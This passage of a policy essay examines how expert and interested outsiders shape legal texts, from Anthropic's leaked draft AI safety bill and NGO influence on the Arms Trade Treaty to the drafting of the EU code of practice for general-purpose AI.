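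In June 2026 Anthropic published its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for governments to have legal authority to block dangerous AI models. Quartz (2026) reported that the plan would also require independent testing of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The company later gave a confidential draft bill to a few congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October.

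Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the main terms of the draft bill. AI companies would have to write safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the models. The companies could pay these evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

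Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to issue the order. The bill would also override some state laws on AI, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, notes that it exempted child-safety and civil-rights laws.

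Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the House had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, identifies several ways in which Anthropic's version was weaker:

- **Evaluators could certify themselves.** Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome checks.
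- **The judge would owe no deference to the government or the evaluators.** The judge would also have to weigh the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not mention the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use.
- **State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model over catastrophic risks.** Calvin thought this would probably make a model harder to stop than it is under existing law.
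- **The Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or for safe models.** Only Congress could make the rules stricter, however quickly AI changed.

Hashim also credits the draft with improving on the FRONTIER Act in some areas. The draft had good provisions on company security, and it covered models that escape containment and AI systems that carry out AI research.

### The company's reply

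Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics within days. He said that policymakers had wanted to see Anthropic's ideas written as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything the company hoped Congress would pass. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and disputes most of it.

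Cimino promised new wording on overriding state law, to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He replied that the numbers in the threshold for blocking a model came from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider them. This only partly defends the threshold, because California's SB 53 uses those numbers to define the risks that companies must plan for and report on. They are much more restrictive as a condition for stopping a model.

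Cimino defended the role of judges more firmly, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. Over the summer, the federal government had imposed export controls that shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models, after hurried phone calls between officials and company executives. Any company might reasonably want a judge to review such a decision. Mowshowitz accepts that officials could abuse the power, but he thinks the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI accidents may be irreversible.

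EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not read the draft. In December he said that his staff had gone beyond their task by writing a complete document, and that its language on state law was too broad. In October a company spokesperson had called the same proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Carelessness may explain the difference, but the known mistakes mostly gave AI companies more protection from regulators.

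### Signs that separate expertise from capture

The three texts suggest some questions to ask about any draft. The answers below are judgements based on the histories above.

| Question | TRIPS | Aircraft Protocol | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who funds the drafter? | Owners of patents and copyrights | Aircraft makers, lessors and banks | A company the bill would regulate |
| Who bears the cost of a mistake? | Mostly patients and consumers | Lenders, if the rules are too weak; an airline's staff and other creditors, if they are too strong | Mostly the public, if a dangerous model stays in use |
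| Could opponents amend or refuse the text? | Formally yes, but often under threat of sanctions | Yes, including the main insolvency clause | Yes, once they could read it |
| Does the text favour its author? | Strongly | Yes, though airlines can gain too | In its limits on regulators, yes; its testing and reporting duties cost the author something |

Funding is the easiest of these to check and probably the least informative. Companies with a stake in the outcome paid for all three texts, and the results differ a good deal. Unpaid or charitable drafters can also serve their own interests, as the ICRC may have done when it kept a state's own persecuted nationals out of the Geneva Conventions. A drafter's funding is a good reason to read the text closely, but it isn't evidence that a clause is bad.

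It is more useful to consider who would be harmed by a mistake. Lenders lose money if a repossession clause is unclear, so the Aviation Working Group had a strong reason to write that part well. It had much less reason to worry about an insolvent airline's workers. If one of Anthropic's models caused a disaster, the company would face lawsuits and lose trust, but most of the harm would fall on other people. Expert drafting therefore needs the most checking where errors would mainly harm people other than the experts.

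Opponents can correct a draft only if they can see it and can refuse it without suffering too much for doing so. Developing countries could speak in the TRIPS negotiations, but many faced American sanctions if they refused. Safety advocates faced no such threat over Anthropic's bill, and the company promised changes within four days of the bill's publication. But the advocates could object only because someone leaked the text. If a member of Congress had introduced it under their own name, readers might never have learned who wrote it.

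A clause that benefits its author is weak evidence of capture if it also does its stated job, as the court review in Anthropic's bill might. One-sided clauses are more suspicious, because a drafter with no stake in the outcome would probably have covered both sides. TRIPS gave detailed rights to owners and few to users, and Anthropic's draft directed judges to consider the harm of blocking a model but didn't mention the harm of not blocking it.

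Comparing a draft with another author's text on the same subject also helps show whether the drafter's interests shaped it. In July, *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called an early version of the House bill the best federal framework yet proposed, but worse than nothing as written because of its sweeping override of state laws. Anthropic's draft treated most state laws in much the same way, so the company's authorship alone can't explain this feature. The self-certified evaluators and the ban on state suspensions were not in the FRONTIER Act, so they are better evidence that Anthropic's interests shaped its draft.

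## Comparisons across many negotiations, and survey experiments

Outsiders were prominent in most of the cases described so far, which may make their success look more common than it is. Some researchers have tried to correct for this by comparing NGO influence across many negotiations. Others have used software to measure how much treaties copy from one another, or run experiments to see whether the public cares who took part.

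### Telling influence from attendance

Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, complained that researchers tended to take NGO influence for granted. They proposed a stricter test, under which an NGO has influence when it deliberately gives negotiators information and the negotiators then behave differently than they otherwise would have. Attending a conference isn't enough, and neither is getting the treaty the NGO wanted, because governments may have wanted the same thing.

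To apply the test, a researcher uses documents, interviews and notes from the meetings to trace an idea from the NGO's paper to a delegate's proposal and the final text, then asks whether the idea would have reached the text anyway. Betsill and Corell graded influence as low if NGOs took part without effect, moderate if they changed the course of the talks but not the agreement, and high if they changed both.

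A common scale lets researchers compare negotiations that different people have studied. *NGO diplomacy* (Betsill and Corell, 2008) collects studies of talks on climate change, biosafety, desertification and other issues. In an earlier comparison, Betsill and Corell judged that NGOs had more influence on the 1994 desertification convention than on the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. One likely reason is that limits on greenhouse gases threatened powerful industries.

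The method depends on a judgement about what would have happened without the NGO, and careful researchers could disagree about that. It can also miss demands that NGOs never made. Pietropaoli (2016), in *Binding treaty*, describes how NGOs won a complaints procedure for the UN treaty on economic and social rights, but chose not to press states about their duties beyond their borders. A researcher who counted only the NGOs' stated demands would overestimate their success.

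### A survey of 423 NGOs

Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 900 NGOs for *NGO Influence in International Organizations* (2015). The NGOs, which included business associations and research institutes as well as campaigners, each dealt with the UN, the UN Environment Programme, the African Union, the Council of Europe or the Organization of American States. Between December 2011 and July 2012, 423 of them completed the questionnaire. Each respondent rated its own impact, from 1 to 10, on the body it dealt with most.

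The researchers expected NGOs to gain influence by trading information for access to the people who decide. Officials need to know how a policy would work and who would object to it, and NGOs can tell them. Haas's experts persuade governments because governments trust their knowledge, but Tallberg and his colleagues assumed that NGOs would slant their information and that officials would know it. Officials accept some slant because checking everything would take too much work.

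The table shows how many points an NGO's predicted influence changes on the ten-point scale when one characteristic of the NGO changes and the others stay the same.

| Change in the NGO | UN | UN Environment Programme | Three regional organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| From giving no information to giving it very often | +2.3 | No clear direct effect | No clear effect |
| From no access to many opportunities | +1.6 | +3.3 | +3.6 |
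| More staff | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| More public campaigning | No clear effect | No clear effect | Somewhat lower influence |

Only access mattered in all five organisations. At the UN and its environment programme, NGOs that supplied more information also had more access, as the theory of a trade predicts. The regional organisations fit the theory less well. Tallberg and colleagues suggest this is because NGOs there work more on human rights and security, where governments guard their control closely.

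The finding on staff is surprising, since a larger NGO can attend more meetings. It may partly reflect which NGOs answered the telephone survey. About half of those that declined said they lacked the resources to take part, and the poorest groups may never have approached the UN.

A more serious problem is that NGOs rated themselves. The researchers checked for bias by comparing types of NGO. Those that depend on membership fees have a reason to boast, but they did not rate themselves higher than others. Nor did business groups, which might prefer to seem harmless, rate themselves lower. These checks suggest that bias did not differ between these types of NGO, but they wouldn't reveal whether all NGOs overrated themselves. The same person reported both access and influence, so an optimist would give high answers to both. An organisation may also invite certain NGOs because they are already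 influential.

The survey had few usable answers outside the UN, with 55 for the environment programme and 57 for the three regional bodies combined. It asked about policy in general, and an NGO can influence a UN programme without changing the text of a treaty.

### The Arms Trade Treaty, clause by clause

The 2013 Arms Trade Treaty requires governments to assess the risk of serious abuses before they export tanks, aircraft, small arms and other conventional weapons. It is a good case for studying how NGOs influence a treaty's wording, because they wrote early drafts and left a clear record of what they wanted.

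*The Birth and the Heart of the Arms Trade Treaty* (Wood and Abdul-Rahim, 2015) traces the idea for the treaty to four NGO arms control advocates who met in Amnesty International's London offices in late 1993 and drew up a binding code of conduct. Wood and Abdul-Rahim both worked for Amnesty. In 1997 Óscar Arias, a former president of Costa Rica, and other Nobel Peace laureates published a global version of the code. According to *Breaking New Ground?* (2014), by the Geneva research organisation Small Arms Survey, governments thought this version too ambitious because it amounted to an arms embargo on any country that failed a single test.

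NGOs then rewrote it as the 2001 draft Framework Convention on International Arms Transfers, which presented the rules as consequences of obligations that states already had. ICIP, a peace research institute in Catalonia, credits this change with winning over a growing number of governments. The new approach resembles the Tallinn experts' decision to restate existing law, except that the NGOs still wanted a treaty.

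In 2003 Amnesty, Oxfam and a network of small-arms groups launched the Control Arms campaign. At the time, only Mali, Costa Rica and Cambodia publicly supported a treaty. By 2006, seven governments led by Britain had taken over drafting the UN resolutions, and 153 states voted to begin work on a treaty. The campaign's 2009 document set out principles rather than treaty language, and diplomats were doing the drafting by the time formal negotiations began.

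The table compares some of the campaign's aims with the treaty.

| Subject | What the campaign wanted | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Violence against women, and other gender-based violence | An explicit place in the risk assessment | Exporters must take the risk into account, but it isn't by itself a ground for refusal |
| Risk of serious human rights abuses | No exports where the risk is high | No exports where the risk is "overriding" |
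| Ammunition | Full coverage | Covered by the export rules, but not by those on imports, brokering or record-keeping |
| Sustainable development | An explicit reference | No explicit reference |

The clause on gender-based violence is the campaign's clearest success. No earlier agreement on arms transfers had one, and several states resisted it strongly. Dahle, writing for Amnesty's American section, attributes it to lobbying by Amnesty, Oxfam and two women's networks. But because campaigners insisted on a separate mention, the clause is outside the list of risks that can oblige a government to refuse an export. Small Arms Survey thinks it would have been stronger as an example within that list. Wood and Abdul-Rahim reply, in effect, that the list covers such violence anyway, because it is already a serious human rights violation when state forces commit or tolerate it. Their reading is reasonable,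 but a government that wants to sell the weapons can still read the list as leaving such violence out.

The word "overriding" was a defeat for most governments as well as for the campaign. The large majority of states that spoke on the point preferred "substantial". The United States wanted room to argue that an export's benefits for security could outweigh the danger of abuse, and it prevailed. The first Russian translation used "significant risk" and the first Spanish translation "clear risk", and the UN later corrected both. After the vote, New Zealand announced that it would read "overriding" as "substantial".

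Russia and the United States were among those who opposed covering ammunition, and the treaty's partial coverage was a compromise. In *Power and Change*, Oxfam's own case study, Green and Macdonald count it as a major success because the treaty might have left ammunition out completely. They also believe that African campaigners, who took the lead in talking to Chinese officials, helped persuade China to accept it.

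Oxfam set up a service called ATT Legal to advise small delegations, and by July 2012 it had 65 lawyers on its list. A small group of them attended the negotiations and worked on detailed text with the treaty's supporters. This is close to the trade that Tallberg and his colleagues describe. An evaluation by Britain's aid ministry also noted that governments' statements sometimes repeated Oxfam's material word for word.

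It is less clear how much all this changed the treaty. An outside review praised Oxfam's influence as very unusual, but the reviewers did their interviews while the negotiations were still gathering speed, so they can't have judged the final clauses. Wood and Abdul-Rahim report that the chairman's 2011 proposals reflected many of the coalition's views, and that he and the delegates weakened the proposals before and during the 2012 conference to satisfy sceptical states. This suggests that the campaign influenced the early drafts more than the final bargaining. In the survey, too, NGOs at the UN tended to report more influence if they worked on the early stages of policy.

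*The Role of Civil Society in the International Negotiations*, a detailed study of the coalition's work at the 2012 and 2013 conferences, concludes that the coalition affected important parts of the text. It attributes this success to close work with sympathetic governments, careful handling of information and a worldwide network. Those governments, which included Norway, Mexico and New Zealand, could propose wording that the campaign could only suggest.

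Comparing clauses also misses subjects that nobody negotiated. *Controlling weapons circulation in a postcolonial militarised world* points out that the treaty doesn't cover weapons that governments buy at home or weapons that civilians own. These omissions can't be counted as losses for the campaign, but a different set of experts might have raised them.

### Measuring copied text

*Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?* (Allee and Elsig 2015) searches systematically for copying in treaties. It introduces the search with a mistake in the trade agreement that Canada signed with Peru in 2008, which contained a list of public bodies and goods in Colombia. Canada was negotiating with Colombia at about the same time, and somebody had apparently pasted in the wrong text.

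Their software looks for runs of identical words in two texts. It ignores short runs, since any two treaties will share phrases such as "each of the parties". Here is a small invented example:

- **Earlier text:** Each Party shall publish its export decisions within thirty days of making them.
- **Later text:** Each Party shall publish its export decisions within ninety days of making them, where feasible.

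Suppose a match must be at least five words long, as in Allee and Elsig's study. The first eight words match. The phrase "days of making them" also appears in both texts, but it has only four words, so it doesn't count. Eight of the later text's 15 words, or 53 per cent, therefore come from the earlier one.

The result depends on how long a match must be to count and which text one divides by. If three-word matches counted, the overlap would be 12 words out of 15, or 80 per cent. Without them, 62 per cent of the earlier clause's 13 words survive in the later one. Dividing by the length of the later text shows how much of a treaty is borrowed, and dividing by the length of the earlier text shows how much of a draft was kept.

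Allee and Elsig compared 211 trade agreements signed between 1954 and 2009, each between two countries or between a country and a regional group. For each agreement, they found the one from the same year or earlier whose text matched it best. Half of the agreements took at least 69 per cent of their text from that source. Two agreements that Albania signed in 2003, with Bosnia and Herzegovina and with Moldova, were 99 per cent identical. Changing the length of a match made only a modest difference, and even counting only whole matching sentences lowered average overlap by 10 percentage points.

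The published version of the study reports even more copying. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019), at least 100 agreements took 80 per cent or more of their contents from one existing treaty. Copying was most common among governments with little capacity to draft their own text and among powerful states that wanted to spread their preferred rules.

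Allee and another political scientist, Andrew Lugg, used a similar method on the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that twelve countries signed in 2016. A trade law blog quotes their results at length in *Who Wrote the TPP?* (2016). The ten earlier agreements that most resembled the new one were all American. On average, 80 per cent of the language in earlier American investment chapters reappeared in the new investment chapter, including more than 7,500 words copied exactly.

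### Why copying is not the same as influence

High overlap between two texts is good evidence that one descends from the other, or that both descend from a third, but it can't show who got what they wanted.

In the invented example, the later clause keeps most of the earlier one, but "where feasible" lets a government publish late or not at all. Those two words can undo the whole duty while barely affecting the score. In a real treaty, the Arms Trade Treaty, replacing "substantial" with "overriding" changed a single word, but it may determine whether a government can sell weapons to an abusive army. The Stockholm conference's change from "principles" to "provisions" in 1948 would also have barely affected the score.

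It can also be hard to identify which earlier agreement was the source. Among the agreements that copied most, the second-closest match often overlapped by 80 per cent or more, so removing the supposed source might have changed very little. Many trade agreements may share a common source in the rules of the World Trade Organization. *The Presence of the World Trade Organization within Preferential Trade Agreements* (Allee, Elsig and Lugg, 2016) examines this possibility.

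The reason for copying matters too. Allee and Elsig found that in nearly all the most similar pairs, a country common to both texts was reusing its own wording. A strong country may have imposed its template, or a small ministry may have copied to save work. In the setter model, a state that copies a text because it has no strong view loses nothing to the author.

The Trans-Pacific Partnership shows why treating a country as a single author can be misleading. Its text was largely American, yet it was at least as controversial in the United States as elsewhere, and the United States withdrew in 2017. The blog suggested comparing the agreement with the proposals of different American interest groups to see whose language had survived.

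So far these studies have tracked texts that states wrote or signed. Elsig, Kim and colleagues (2024) extended this research to the overlap between trade agreements and intellectual property rules, which states also make. Trying the method on the NGOs' 2001 draft on arms transfers would bring it closer to the question of expert drafting. That draft would be a good test because several years and many government drafts separate it from the treaty. Software could find the sentences that survived, but someone would still have to read the record to learn why governments kept them.

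### Does the public care who took part?

Survey experiments can more directly test a different question, whether a treaty's authorship makes it more acceptable to the public. Researchers randomly give people different descriptions of the same negotiation. Some might read that civil society groups took part, and others that only governments did. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in average approval is probably due to the description.

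In *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance*, Bernauer and Gampfer (2013) found that people regarded international environmental policy as more legitimate when civil society was involved. This supports a claim that campaigners often make without evidence.

An agreement's legitimacy can come from who took part in negotiating it (input legitimacy) or from how well it works (output legitimacy), and people may care more about the second. Bernauer, Mohrenberg and Koubi (2020) varied information about both procedure and results in *Do citizens evaluate international cooperation based on information about procedural and outcome quality?* Respondents' opinions reacted to both kinds of information.

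In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) reached a similar conclusion from a broader experiment, which covered four countries in different parts of the world and organisations dealing with the economy, security and climate change. They distinguished between democratic qualities, such as wide participation, technocratic qualities, such as the use of expertise, and fairness. All three kinds affected people's opinions of an organisation, both in how it made decisions and in what it achieved. The number of qualities that affected opinions was highest for economic organisations, lower for security organisations and lowest for climate organisations.

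On this evidence, people care about both procedure and results, and doing well on one doesn't excuse doing badly on the other. An expert body may still face objections if its rules work well but its process was closed, or if it consulted everybody but produced something useless.

The exact size of these effects is not very informative. A survey tells people who took part and immediately asks their opinion, whereas most people never learn who drafted a treaty. The effect also depends on how strongly the description is worded. Approval is also only one meaning of legitimacy. Even if respondents like the sound of "civil society", that doesn't answer Anderson's objection that nobody elected it.

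These three experiments also did not test the situation that matters most for expert drafting, in which outsiders write the text that governments then negotiate. They tested only whether outsiders took part or whether an organisation used expertise. People might welcome a scientist who advises a delegation but object to one who writes the treaty. None of the experiments was about AI either, and opinions about climate campaigners may not carry over to AI researchers, some of whom have worked for the companies they want to regulate.

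### Quiet influence and visible participation

Both the survey of NGOs and the history of the Arms Trade Treaty indicate that outsiders need access to the people who can propose text, and that providing useful information helps them get that access. The studies of copying suggest that a ready-made draft would be most welcome to governments with few lawyers, which copy the most and which Oxfam's legal service was meant to help. An expert's model clause could save these governments a lot of work, but they may also be the least able to notice any flaws in it.

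NGOs that did more public campaigning did not report more influence in the survey, yet campaigns did much to bring about the treaties on landmines and arms transfers. Timing probably explains this apparent conflict. In its first years, Control Arms used petitions and publicity, mostly in national capitals, to persuade governments that there should be a treaty. Once diplomats were arguing over clauses in New York, lawyers and friendly delegations became more useful. The survey covered NGOs already working inside international organisations, so it would mostly reflect the later stage.

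Respondents in the experiments reward participation they are told about, but much of the most effective influence happens in private conversations with delegates. A government could therefore gain more approval by inviting NGOs to a public hearing and ignoring them than by quietly adopting an expert's draft.

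## Observing AI rules being drafted: the EU code for general-purpose AI

The European Union asked thirteen outside researchers to lead the drafting of its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The survey experiments did not cover outsiders who write the rules themselves. The European Commission published three drafts before the final version of July 2025, so readers can trace how individual clauses changed.

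### A voluntary code with binding duties behind it

The code is part of EU law, not a treaty, and is signed by companies rather than states. It is based on the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies directly in every member state without ratification. The Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many kinds of task. Article 53 covers documentation and copyright. Article 55 adds duties for the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

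Article 55 requires companies to evaluate these models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but it doesn't list the risks or explain how to test for them. Article 56 provides for a code to fill in such details. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, though every version states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that refuse to sign must show compliance in some other way.

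The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can now demand information, order recalls and impose fines.

A company that rejects the code still has to obey the Act, whereas a state that rejects a treaty can usually carry on as before. In the setter model, this gives the code's drafters an unusually favourable fallback.

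### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, chose the chairs and vice-chairs in September 2024, so they had a mandate, as the ICRC did for the Geneva Conventions. The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the selection criteria as expertise, experience, independence (including no financial interests), and gender and geographic diversity.

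Computer scientist Nuria Oliver and law professor Alexander Peukert led the work on transparency and copyright. Matthias Samwald led the work on assessing risks, Yoshua Bengio on technical ways to reduce them, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, on company governance. Bengio is one of the most cited AI researchers and has warned publicly about AI's dangers. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and six vice-chairs wrote the safety and security chapter.

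Around 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment. The drafters received 427 submissions before they started, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Companies that provide AI models also had their own workshops with the chairs. The European Commission promised in *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) to share the minutes of these workshops with all participants.

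The schedule was tight. The first draft came out on 14 November 2024 with two weeks for comments, the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. The Act set a deadline of early May for the code, but the Commission published it in July. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised the open process but found its speed and the technical knowledge it required a barrier to taking part. Small delegations face the same barriers at diplomatic conferences.

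However, delegates at such a conference can amend the text by vote, while participants here could only try to persuade the chairs, who decided what to change. The AI Office and a board of member states' representatives then had to judge whether the result was adequate. The chairs therefore had more control over the drafting than the ICRC did in 1949.

### How three safety clauses changed

The table compares the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) with the later versions. The final column comes from the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

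| Clause | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Six, including large-scale discrimination | Five, still including discrimination | Discrimination becomes optional | Four, without discrimination |
| Outside evaluation before release | Required | Required only in some cases | Harder to avoid | Required, with two exceptions |
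| Incident reports | Serious incidents and near-misses | Serious incidents; near-misses encouraged | Serious incidents, now with deadlines, and near-misses | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days |

The four risks in the final list are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The first draft also listed the use of AI to automate AI research, which the second draft moved into the risk of losing human oversight.

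### Why discrimination left the list

The drafters did reduce the code's coverage of discrimination. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) explains their reasoning. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and the drafters took this to exclude harms that less advanced models can also cause. They added that other laws, including the EU's data protection rules and the Act's own rules on AI systems, were better suited to handling such harms.

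The center, a digital rights campaign group, replied that those laws mostly cover finished products or very large platforms. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model might then have to deal with biases it can't trace, because the code required little disclosure about training data. The center also cited research in which larger language models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. If that finding holds generally, discrimination can grow with capability and might meet the drafters' own test.

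The Act gave both sides some support. Its definition includes the word "specific", which favours the drafters, but it also mentions fundamental rights, and the Act's introductory text gives discrimination as an example.

The final version restored part of what the third draft had removed. Companies must look for systemic risks beyond the four, and the examples they must draw on include discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material. But they must act on such a risk only if they judge it specific to the most advanced capabilities. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, said in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* that the final text included important provisions on fundamental rights, but also that "model providers obtained important concessions".

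It is hard to tell whose preferences this list reflects. A shorter list saves companies work, but this one also closely matches the interests of AI safety researchers, who study weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control much more than discrimination. Equality lawyers with the same mandate would probably have produced a different list.

### Outside evaluation: weakened, then restored

The code's first draft required "sufficient independent expert testing" before a company released one of the most advanced models. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* called this a new feature.

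The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) is unusually useful as a drafting record because the chairs added notes on why they changed each clause. Companies objected to the clause on outside assessment because few qualified evaluators existed and it could turn into a system of approval before release. Other participants insisted on mandatory testing. The chairs compromised by requiring outside assessors only if a company couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond those already on the market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. The company could also publicly disagree with the assessors' conclusions and release the model anyway.

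The third draft moved back towards the first. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thought the safeguards as a whole had been "considerably diluted" since the first draft, but welcomed that it would be harder for companies to exempt themselves from outside assessment. Technology industry groups called the requirement for outside assessment "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*.

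The final text keeps the requirement, with two exceptions. The first applies when a new model is about as safe as an existing one, or safer. The new model's scores on relevant tests must be no higher than the older model's, so this exception should mostly cover small updates and cheaper versions. The second applies when a company searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. The company must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

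The search exception is easier to abuse. A company could offer terms that no good evaluator would accept and then report that nobody suitable had applied. The code limits this by requiring companies to give evaluators adequate time and access, including, where appropriate, access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

This clause is the best evidence that the drafters had influence of their own. The Act did not clearly require outside testing, and companies opposed the requirement throughout, but it stayed in the code. However, civil society groups also supported it, and the first draft drew on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that leading companies had already made. Companies may have objected less to the testing itself than to losing control over when to do it.

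### Incidents and near-misses

The first draft called for companies to report both serious incidents and near-misses. The second only encouraged them to report near-misses, but the third apparently made it a duty again.

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper that argues the companies' side and appears in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that the Act covers only confirmed incidents. The final version is largely in line with this objection. A near-miss doesn't need its own report, but it may oblige a company to reassess its model, and the full report on a serious incident must include any related near-misses the company has detected.

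The rest of the clause became stricter. The first two drafts had set no deadlines, but the third introduced them. The final text sets four, which run from when a company learns that its model was involved:

- **Two days** for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.
- **Five days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying itself out of the company's control.
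- **Ten days** for a death.
- **Fifteen days** for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Companies must also keep their records for at least five years, up from one year in the second draft. Respondents to the first draft had liked the clause but asked the chairs to make it clearer. Fixed deadlines do make it clearer, though companies had probably hoped for less strict terms.

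### What the companies' side asked for

The position paper asked the drafters to make outside evaluation voluntary and to remove harmful manipulation from the main list of risks, but they did neither. They mostly agreed to its request on near-misses. They also seem to have accepted its objection to an early assessment of each new model, due four weeks after a company notified the Commission. The final version requires only a general safety framework by that deadline, setting out how the company manages risk across its models.

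Companies got some of the paperwork changes the paper asked for, but neither of its two larger requests. That isn't a corporate takeover of the drafting. But one paper can't represent all of their lobbying, and experienced lobbyists ask for more than they expect to get.

Companies also benefited from changes that received less attention. The first draft called for companies to publish their safety frameworks and their reports on each model, with sensitive parts removed. Under the final text, they publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The third draft dropped the performance indicators that would have made compliance easier to measure. The second draft had a separate commitment to protect whistleblowers, but the final chapter mentions avoiding retaliation only as one example of a healthy company culture.

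The Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the third draft largely recorded what companies already did or had promised to do. If so, the drafters had anticipated the companies' reactions, as the theory of drafting predicts, and counting later changes would underestimate the companies' influence. But the institute also saw value in turning scattered promises into one standard for the whole industry.

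### Complaints about access

In June 2025, shortly before the final text appeared, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access. They wrote that these companies had private meetings and were the only participants to see the latest version of the text. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati worked on EU policy at The Future Society, a non-profit. Both were well placed to hear about such meetings and openly wanted a stricter code.

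Campaign groups had made similar complaints earlier. In April, Euronews (2025) reported on an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which concluded from interviews and lobbying papers that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages". Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". In June, the two groups made a further complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. They claimed that consultancies hired by the Commission to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, 2025) and that the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns (Table.Media, *GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025).

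Industry made the opposite complaint, that the code demanded too much. The US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to object. Each side has a reason to complain whatever the text says, so complaints from both don't prove that it is balanced.

The Commission had described the safeguards in its process well before Nemitz and Oueslati's article. Besides promising to share the minutes, it said in March that the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on others' models (European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025)). The chairs called themselves independent and said they tried to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible. In a statement accompanying the final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, those responsible for the safety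 chapter wrote that they had used feedback from companies, civil society and independent experts, and had made "difficult trade-offs". None of these statements addresses the charge that some companies saw the last version before everyone else.

Separate workshops for AI companies are easy to defend, because the companies know how their models work and what testing costs, and they have to follow the code. Showing the companies a late draft that others can't see is much harder to justify, because a charity or university could also have found mistakes in it.

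Some of the changes came before the final stage that Nemitz and Oueslati criticised. By March, assessing the risk of discrimination was already optional and the rules on publication were looser. Between March and July, companies got what they wanted on near-misses but still faced outside evaluation and reporting deadlines. Company influence may therefore have mattered more in the earlier rounds. Alternatively, late lobbying may have blocked improvements to the final text, but comparing drafts can't show this.

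### Signatures as a bargaining tool

Nemitz and Oueslati also argued that some officials had come to judge the code by how many large companies signed it. A company could then press for changes by threatening not to sign. The political setting made this threat more effective. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) noted that since the Act's adoption the Commission had turned towards cutting red tape and catching up with competitors, which left the code in a difficult position.

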